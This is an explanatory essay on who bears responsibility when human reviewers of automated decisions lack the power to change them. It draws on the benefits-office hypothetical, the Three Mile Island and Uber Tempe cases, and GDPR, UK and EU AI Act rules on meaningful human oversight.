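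If the reviewer takes the blame, that could even make things worse for the man. Thompson points out that when an official declares "I accept full responsibility", public debate often stops, and nobody looks into what other officials did. A reviewer's signature could protect the office even more easily, because the office could dismiss her and carry on as before. The man should therefore be able to demand an explanation and compensation from the office, whatever its staff have signed.

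## The view that those who set up powerless oversight are responsible

Someone at the benefits office decided that the reviewer could file requests but not correct payments, and that nobody had to read what she wrote. On the fifth view, that person is responsible for the lost flat, because whoever chose to withhold a power from an overseer should answer for the harm that the power would have prevented.

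People who hold this view worry that the reviewer will otherwise get the blame, because only she saw the file and she is the easiest person to accuse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that accidents involving automated systems often end this way. The term compares the person blamed to a car's crumple zone, because she protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, much as a crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

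### Blaming the control room

One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down and backup cooling started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain out, and the backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

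Nothing in the control room showed that those valves were closed. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

On 11 April, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and kept the reactor running, and the designers had decided what the operators could see.

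Elish's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Automation divides control of a system among its designers, managers, regulators and operators.
2. Rules and public opinion still treat the operator as if she had most of the control.
3. She has to take over when the automation fails, often suddenly and out of practice, which people do badly.
4. If the machine did what its designers specified, she seems to be the only part of the system that failed.
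5. She therefore takes the blame, and few people ask about those who designed her job.

Aviation rules can have this effect even when nobody intends it. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, as designed, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. A junior pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

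Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had entered the commands, but the lawsuits and the press blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had found the fault. She adds that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault.

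The benefits reviewer is less safe from blame than those technicians. The loss of one flat would not be major news, but her own request proves that she saw the error. Investigators in a hurry could treat it as proof that she let the error through.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and wrote about public perceptions, mainly in America, so the article cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. There is some sign that courts unfairly blame them too. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold a human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the more distant people who designed, bought or deployed them.

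### What a powerless reviewer is good for

An organisation may benefit from a reviewer who cannot change anything. Ben Green, who compiled the list of more than forty American oversight policies, argued in 2022 that such policies legitimise flawed government algorithms and let the agencies that use them and the vendors that sell them avoid accountability.

This could happen in the benefits office. Before the system goes live, a councillor asks whether software should be deciding people's rent. The office replies that a trained member of staff reviews every decision, and the councillor never asks how often the software is wrong. After the man loses his flat, the office can say its reviewer should have caught the mistake, and the vendor can say it designed the software for use with human review.

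Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that the more AI is involved in a legal decision, the less legitimate people think it is. Crootof and colleagues infer that a human in the loop could make a decision look more legitimate, even if that person's explanations are inaccurate. This supports Green only indirectly, because it does not show that a reviewer without power reassures people as much as one with power.

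Crootof and colleagues distinguish several jobs that a human in the loop may do. One is to be a "liability sponge", a phrase they take from Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes the blame with no real ability to affect the outcome. Another is to "stand in" for regulation, by showing that somebody has done something about the risks. They use "warm body" for someone whose presence protects their own job, as when doctors insist that AI should assist rather than replace them.

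Other writers, including Htin in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, sometimes use "warm body" for any overseer without influence. The original meaning is worth keeping separate, because a doctor who keeps a job as a warm body benefits from the arrangement and may have plenty of power, while a liability sponge has no power and takes the blame for other people's mistakes.

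The power a reviewer needs depends on her purpose. Crootof and colleagues say that someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone who is there to justify decisions needs only to understand them. For a liability sponge, who is there to take the blame, "mere powerless presence" may be enough. An office that tells the public its reviewer corrects errors, but doesn't let her correct them, has therefore misdescribed her job. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators should make organisations state the human's purpose, and could presume bad faith if an organisation refuses or gives a false answer.

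Powerless oversight can shift blame onto overseers without anyone intending it. The office may have bought the cheapest version of the software and added a comment box later. Elish says that operators can become moral crumple zones by accident. Crootof and colleagues describe Green's proposed remedy as a move from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions.

### Why the choice carries responsibility

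Even if people blame the reviewer unfairly, the claim that the office deserves the blame needs a separate argument, which the conditions of control and knowledge for responsibility provide.

The managers had the control the reviewer lacked. They could have given her an override, paid somebody to read her requests, or delayed each cut by two weeks. They did not know about this man, but they knew the system would make mistakes, because otherwise they would have had no reason to employ a reviewer.

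The low cost of preventing the harm also counts against them. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Htin applies it to companies that build AI systems, but it fits the office well. Suppose again that one file in 200 contains an error that costs the claimant £5,000. The reviewer sees 400 files a day, so claimants lose £10,000 a day on average. If she notices half of the errors, a clerk who acted on her requests could prevent £5,000 of that daily loss, for perhaps £150 a day. The reviewer had no way to buy this protection herself. In Learned Hand's terms, B is £150 and PL is £5,000, so it is careless not to hire the clerk.

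The claim covers only harm that the missing power would have prevented. If the reviewer would have overlooked the man's file anyway because she had 72 seconds to read it, an override button would not have saved his flat. In that case, the manager who chose to give her 400 files a day should answer for that choice.

Several people may share responsibility for the choice. If the vendor supplied an override and the office switched it off, the office is responsible for its absence. If the vendor never built one and the office bought the software without asking, both are responsible. A government department that forbids overrides, as Australia's does for some aged-care decisions, has made the choice for everyone below it. Lawmakers can also be responsible, since Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to perform a task they cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach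 their duty. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A junior programmer who built the comment box to the office's instructions bears little responsibility.

There can be good reasons to withhold an override. The operators at Three Mile Island did their worst damage by overriding an automatic safety system. Suppose reviewers with an override would correct 60 wrong payments a month but make 90 correct ones wrong. Managers who knew this would be right to withhold the override, and it would be odd to blame them for the 60 errors that remained.

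But the man who lost his flat would still have a claim. He was harmed by a policy that protects other claimants, and the office that adopted it can afford to compensate him and should explain the policy to him. The managers should also have considered giving reviewers the power only to delay a cut, which cannot do much harm to a claimant whose payment is correct. The fifth view is therefore better supported as a claim about who must explain and compensate than about who deserves blame. Blame also depends on why the managers withheld the power to override and what they knew.

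### A safety driver who could have braked

The best-known case of an overseer taking the blame for an automated system is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its official report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez, the operator, could take control immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing a red knob. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

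The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
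|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors first detect Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds its first alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the pause ended, the software still would not brake hard, because they had designed it to do so only if it could prevent a crash, not just make it less severe. The engineers were relying on the operator to notice the danger for herself.

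The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

Vasquez therefore had the power to prevent the death, and enough time to use it if she had been watching. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for one.

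This makes the case for blaming her much stronger than the case for blaming an overseer who can only advise. To put her in the benefits reviewer's position, we would have to disconnect the pedals and the wheel and give her a button that sent the car a request to stop. If she had seen Herzberg, pressed the button in time and watched the car drive on, few people would think the death was her fault.

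### What Uber had taken away

Uber had also removed several other safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test with a real car and a moving dummy, the Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

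Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, which would have shown whether operators were using their phones.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their growing trust in the automation as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame, so its ranking of causes does not show who was most guilty.

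Within days of the crash, long before the investigation finished, a San Francisco newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief as saying that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the driver were possible. Elish cites this interview as an early sign of a moral crumple zone. Elish wrote before the final report, when there was still some doubt about whether Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen. The investigators later found no sign that she was using it just before the crash. The police chief may have been right to suspect her, but it was much too early to clear the company.

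### Who answered for the crash

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (Arizona State Law Journal).

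Uber escaped criminal liability, but some accounts of the case go too far in saying that it escaped all liability. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, Smart Cities Dive reported. But Woodall (2018), in *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim*, reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband eleven days after the crash, on undisclosed terms. A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding fault, so nobody can say how much responsibility a jury would have assigned to the company.

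Htin mentions the settlement but still calls Vasquez a liability sponge who absolved the failures of the car's design. This is partly right, because her conviction drew attention away from Uber's decisions, which affected every car in its test fleet, while she was watching only one. But Crootof and colleagues use the term for someone who has no meaningful ability to affect the outcome, and Vasquez was able to brake the car.

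Htin also argues that anyone who has to watch a reliable machine for hours will become distracted, as Vasquez did, because the brain loses focus and looks for stimulation. The investigators agreed that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse at it as the machine gets better. But Vasquez streamed the show for the whole trip, so boredom on that drive cannot explain why she started. Boredom on her 73 earlier drives might explain it, and Uber could have found out by watching its own recordings.

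### Feeling responsible for a crash nobody could stop

Overseers may also blame themselves. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants with more than one action felt more responsible for the final, unavoidable crash and felt that they had done more to cause it.

This suggests that an organisation can make overseers feel responsible by giving them options, even if none of them works. A benefits reviewer with a menu of six kinds of request might feel worse about the lost flat than one with a single comment box, even if nobody read the requests or the comments. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Elish points out that people who blame themselves for an accident may not use their legal rights, so the feeling could have practical consequences.

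Participants who had lost their choice felt less responsible themselves, but their answers about how responsible the drone's developer was did not differ significantly from the other participants' answers. If overseers in real organisations react in the same way, taking away their power could leave them feeling that nobody in particular is at fault for the harm. The questionnaire did not mention the organisation that set up the oversight, which would be responsible according to the fifth view.

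One result supports designers who restrict overseers. In the first nine emergencies, the software always left a correct action available, and people who had only that action made better and faster decisions than everyone else. Cutting the options from six to two brought no such improvement. The restriction therefore helped only when it removed nearly all of the choice, and in a real system it would help only if the software were right.

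The experiment is a limited guide to real oversight. No one could get hurt, participants had at most seven seconds to decide, and even those given only one action could reject it. Faas and colleagues think rejecting every action probably felt like having no choice, because it could not resolve the emergency. Submitting a change request that nobody reads may feel the same, but they did not test this.

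### Careless overseers

One objection is that this view excuses careless overseers. If Uber is responsible for the design of the job, Vasquez might say that the company should have expected her to get bored. The colleague who saw the error and filed nothing might likewise blame her silence on the benefits office, because it ignored requests.

Blaming one person for a harm does not reduce the blame another deserves. A shop owner may be foolish to leave the till open overnight, since it makes theft more likely, but the thief is no less guilty. Vasquez was at fault for watching a television show when she had agreed to watch the road, and Uber was also at fault for relying on her attention without checking that she was paying any. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human in the loop may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.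 Even if this view is right that others are responsible for the powers an overseer lacked, she is still responsible for how she used the powers she had.

The case of the silent colleague is harder because she might not have bothered to use an override even if she'd had one. The office can therefore say that withholding it made no difference. She can reply that filing a request would have made no difference either, because nobody read them. If we accepted both excuses, nobody would be responsible for a loss that a careful reviewer and a careful office could have prevented together.

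The reviewer's excuse clears her of blame for the man's lost flat, but not for neglecting her job. The office's excuse is worse because the office cut the payment. It had a duty to pay him the right amount, and it broke that duty regardless of what the reviewer would have done with the power to override. He can therefore claim his rent from the office without proving that she would have overridden the decision.

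The office may also have helped make her careless. Investigators found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to Vasquez's long distraction, and a reviewer who learns that nobody reads her requests has even less reason to pay attention than a driver with working brakes. This reduces her blame if she gradually stopped checking after years without a reply, but much less if she is new and closes the file in her first week because she wants to go to lunch.

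## When the law refuses to count powerless review as human oversight

After the man loses his flat, the benefits office could tell him that a trained member of staff reviewed the cut. European data protection law allows a judge to find that, for legal purposes, no one reviewed it. The judge would be deciding only whether the reviewer's work counts as human involvement in the decision, not whether she is to blame. If it doesn't count, the office owes the man protections it may have thought he didn't need.

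### Authority to change the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.

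Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in February 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", such as by paying someone to glance at each decision. The person must consider all the relevant data and have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes the guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

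The benefits reviewer was competent and looked at the right data, but she had no authority to change the payment. Under the guidelines, the decision therefore counts as the software's alone, even though a person read the file and found the mistake.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar approach in its 2025 TechDispatch paper, *Human oversight of automated decision-making*. It defines a human operator as someone with enough authority to override the system, which excludes overseers who can only advise. It also describes as flawed the assumption that human supervision of a system means no automated decision-making takes place. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it is better evidence of how regulators think than of what the law requires.

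### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Reviewers may have authority on paper and still not count as human oversight. Uber used software called ERAF to look for signs of driver fraud, and a risk team in Kraków examined the cases it flagged. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

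Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of them. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced those decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The judges also had no examples or figures for cases that the employees had decided after talking to a driver. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

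An interview is imperfect evidence of independent judgment, because an employee can listen and still follow the software's proposal, or weigh a file carefully without calling anyone. But an interview can at least give the employee information the software lacked, and Uber offered little other evidence that its employees had thought for themselves.

The guidelines require both the power to decide and evidence that the reviewer exercised judgement. The Kraków team fails this test because Uber could not show that its members had exercised any judgement, although they had the power to decide. The benefits reviewer's request shows that she exercised judgement, because it explains the mistake, but she also fails the test because she had no power to decide.

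These rulings can be expensive for companies. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the appeal judgment, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account deactivations. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in that case, in the words of CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so it did not concern powerless reviewers. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

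### When a recommendation is the decision

An organisation might also argue that its software only makes a recommendation and that somebody else decides. The EU's Court of Justice considered this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

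The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22, and the lender could not explain the score because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* calls the ruling a broad interpretation of Article 22.

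The benefits reviewer makes recommendations to software, the reverse of the arrangement in SCHUFA, but the judgment still shows that calling something a recommendation does not settle who decides. An office whose system granted nearly every change request could therefore argue that its reviewers effectively made the decisions. That argument might fail, because the Court did not consider that situation and the guidelines still require reviewers to have authority, and it would certainly not help an office whose system ignored the reviewer's request in the disputed case.

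### The British test

The benefits office pays in pounds, so suppose it is in Britain. On 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), fully replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to make request-only review count as meaningful involvement.

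Parliament set a much lower standard for human involvement in the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if no human has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A request form that somebody reads would count as such an opportunity. Since Parliament used "influence" for the intelligence services and "meaningful" involvement for everyone else, it probably meant to require more than influence from an ordinary benefits office.

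Britain's data protection regulator read the law this way in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human reviewer should be able to influence the outcome and have "discretion and authority to alter the decision". They should also understand the system's logic and limits and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The review must take place before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it.

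Only entering data for the system does not count as human oversight either. Australia's aged-care assessors do more than that, since they interview people and form clinical views. But if Britain used the same tool, gathering information for it would not amount to meaningful involvement in the classification.

The guidance is still a draft. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November the Commission still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It must also write a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, but the code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of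 Practice*.

### What the benefits office owes the man

In one of the regulator's examples, which is close to the benefits case, software evaluates whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. The regulator notes that the amount could affect the person's ability to rent a home, and it treats the decision as solely automated and as having a significant effect.

Unlike the organisation in the example, the office has a reviewer, but her review almost certainly does not count as human oversight. She meets some of the criteria, because she examined the relevant data and understood the error. But she had no authority to alter the payment and no influence on it, since the system did not take her input into account. The office also showed her the decision only on the morning it took effect.

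This does not by itself make the cut unlawful. The regulator describes the new British rules as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The office may let software decide alone if it gives the man information about the decision and lets him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as medical records, the office would also need either the man's explicit consent or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

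The office breaks these rules if it uses the reviewer as a reason to leave out the safeguards. For example, if its letter tells the man that staff review every decision but gives him no way to reach anyone who can restore his payment, the office is in breach whether the reviewer filed a request or closed the file without comment.

But if the letter explains the decision and tells the man how to reach an officer who can correct it quickly, the office could comply with these rules while its reviewer kept filing requests that nobody read. British data protection law allows powerless review but doesn't let an office substitute it for the safeguards.

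But the officer who hears the man's challenge needs the power to change the decision. The Act does not define "human intervention", but sending his complaint back to a reviewer who can only file another request would hardly count as one.

If the office were in an EU country, it would need a law that authorised fully automated benefit decisions and protected claimants, because it has no contract with the man that requires automation and he has not consented to it. Without such a law, the office would breach Article 22 by cutting the payment, however good its appeals process was.

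### A power to override under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further, because it requires overseers of high-risk systems to have certain powers. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include deciding whether public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

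- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor how it runs;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It so applies when managers forbid overseers to use an override, while Article 14 applies when the software has none.

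An overseer's ability to "disregard" an output matters when software advises a person, who can then do something else. A provider might argue that this ability is enough for its system to comply. But in the benefits office the system sets the payment itself, so the man gets nothing even if the reviewer disregards the result. Only a power to override or reverse the decision, or to stop it before it takes effect, would have helped him.

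Providers have a better argument in the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which apply to the whole list, so the Act does not guarantee every overseer every power. If a system must act within milliseconds, a human override may be impossible. A provider could also argue that reviewers might do more harm than good with an override, but it would still have to explain why it had not let them delay a cut.

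The word "authority" in Article 26(2) is also open to argument, because the article does not specify what the overseer must have authority to do. If it is read together with Article 14, the authority should cover whichever powers the provider built for the overseer. An office could claim that authority to file requests is enough, but that would make the word almost meaningless, since any member of the public can file a request.

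No court can yet apply these duties to the benefits system. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from August 2028. Until these duties apply to the benefits system, GDPR is the stronger protection for a claimant in the EU.

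| Rule | When it applies | Who has the duty | If the reviewer can only request a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Now, in the EU | The office | The office is in breach unless a law, a contract or consent permits full automation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Now, in Britain | The office | The office is in breach if it leaves out the safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | From 2 December 2027 | The provider | The provider is probably in breach if it built no way to change or hold back a decision |
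| AI Act, Article 26(2) | From 2 December 2027 | The deployer, here the office | The office is probably in breach if the power exists and it forbids her to use it |

### What the rules leave unsaid about the reviewer

The reviewer does not appear in the third column. GDPR puts its main duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and the AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers. The reviewer is not a deployer, because she uses the system under the office's authority. A regulator could therefore use these articles to fine the office for how it arranged her job, but not to fine her for holding it.

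The articles do not protect her either. Her employer can still discipline her for neglecting her work, and a court can still consider whether she was negligent. A finding that her involvement was not meaningful does not settle either issue, because it can rest on different facts. If it rests on her lack of authority, it supports her claim that she could not have saved the man's flat. But if she could override the system and approved files without opening them, it would be evidence against her.

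The finding also makes it harder for the office to use her as a moral crumple zone. The office has to say that she could have changed the payment if it wants to blame her for the lost flat, but defending a powerless post means admitting that she could not and that its software decided alone. It might make the first claim in a letter to the man and the second in a letter to its regulator, but a lawyer who obtained both could point out the contradiction.

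### Systems and reviewers that escape the rules

Some software may fall outside these rules even though it leaves overseers just as powerless. Under the British draft guidance, a system that only applies a rule set by a human does not make a decision. The regulator's example is a business that has chosen which payment cards to accept. The AI Act likewise excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The benefits system inferred from wage records that the man had two jobs, which looks more like analysis than applying a rule, but the office could dispute this. TechDispatch, by contrast, counts systems that use predefined rules as automated decision-making. This approach suits the problem better, because a claimant can lose his flat through a simple formula as easily as through machine learning.

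An override may not count as human oversight if nobody uses it. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's commentary, a decision escapes Article 22 only if someone has the power to review and modify the result and actually exercises it. A reviewer who reads a file properly and agrees with the system has exercised that power, even though she changes nothing. But the record looks the same if she has 72 seconds for each file and clicks "approve" to keep up, so an office would need evidence that she actually reviews the files, not just that she has an override button.

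Helbing also says the stage at which the review takes place does not matter, while the British regulator insists that it come before the decision takes effect. The regulator's view is more useful to claimants. A thorough review two months after the cut would have restored the man's payment, but he would already have lost his flat.

Giving reviewers real authority can also take some rights away from claimants. Britain's four safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so the man could lose his right to them if the reviewer could override the system but used that power badly. The Amsterdam judges also limited the GDPR right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticised this limit because software can be crucial even when a person takes the final decision. He prefers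 the approach of Austria's regulator, which granted a request for such information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

Public bodies have other duties that reduce the problem. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British public services, points out that other laws still require human review and transparency for many automated decisions outside the old Article 22. A claimant whose payment stopped may therefore have a right to know why, but he might need a lawyer to find out which law gives him that right.

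## Measuring how much a recommendation decides

British data protection law treats a decision differently depending on whether a reviewer's involvement was "meaningful", but it gives no scale for measuring this. The argument about blame also lacks a measure of influence. People who think nobody is responsible for what they could not prevent will excuse the benefits reviewer because she had at most influence over the payment, while people who think influence can be enough will want to know how much she had. How often her requests change anything is a factual question, and answering it may reduce the disagreement.

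### Questions whose answers matter

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, approach the question using the oracle machine, an imaginary computer from the theory of computation that can pause, query an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In their account, the AI system is the computer and the human is the oracle. They treat uninvited interventions the same way, so an unprompted change request also counts.

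They call a question to the human a "real query" if the computation can take different paths depending on the answer and more than one output is still possible afterwards. The second condition rules out cases where every path leads to the same result. For example, if the benefits system reads a request and recalculates the payment by another method, but is certain to arrive at zero again, the request was not a real query.

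The human may also be able to halt the machine. But a halt produces no output, so the power to halt does not make a query real. Chiodo and colleagues then define three types of human involvement:

- In trivial monitoring, the system puts questions to the human but none is a real query. The human can only let the computation finish or halt it.
- In endpoint action, the system makes exactly one real query and gives the human's answer as its output.
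- In involved interaction, the system makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance.

Each type matches a standard notion in computability theory. Trivial monitoring is a total function, which the machine can always compute alone. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine passes the problem to an oracle once and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine can consult the oracle any number of times. For example, a route planner might offer a driver a single route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring), or several routes to choose from (endpoint action). It might also ask when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and who is coming with her, and then suggest the train (involved interaction).

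The benefits reviewer doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. If the system ignores all her requests, she affects its calculations no more than a trivial monitor does. But a trivial monitor can halt the machine, which would have stopped the cut, so she has less power than even the weakest of the three types allows. If the system grants some requests, hers are sometimes real queries. This still isn't endpoint action, because the system can reject her answer, or involved interaction, because she and the system don't have repeated exchanges. The closest match is an arrangement that Chiodo and colleagues mention but do not analyse, in which the machine queries the human once, receives the answer and finishes the calculation itself.

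Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial" to describe the human's part in the computation, not the stakes. They classify Uber's safety driver in Arizona as a trivial monitor, although she could have saved a life by braking. They acknowledge that the power to stop a system may be crucial for safety, but their scheme ranks that power too low to be a good guide to responsibility.

The main distinction in Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) is instead between a gate, a human without whom the system cannot produce a decision, and a switch, a human who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The benefits reviewer is at most a switch, since the system sets payments whether or not she comes to work. A switch is causally necessary only for the outputs that an intervention actually changed. She is therefore a necessary cause of every payment the system corrects at her request,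 but not of the cut she opposed.

Baum and Laux say that a human overseer must also be prepared and in a position to intervene to "substantially reduce" the risks from the AI. They do not set a threshold for "substantially", which they say is difficult to do. A reviewer whose requests succeed once in a thousand times can sometimes change a decision, but she would hardly be an overseer in their sense.

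### How near the outcome was to changing

A common test of whether an act caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test works badly when several acts were each enough to produce the outcome, or when more people acted than the outcome required. If a candidate wins 11 votes to 0, no single voter made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped cause the win.

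Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how many other things would have had to change before the act became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is zero if their act was not a cause of it. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have had to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, no one else would have had to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

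The formula helps with the colleague who saw the error and filed nothing, because she and the office can each use the other's failure as an excuse. Her silence would have decided the outcome if the system had been ready to grant the request, and the system's refusal would have decided it if she had filed one. In each case k is 1, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

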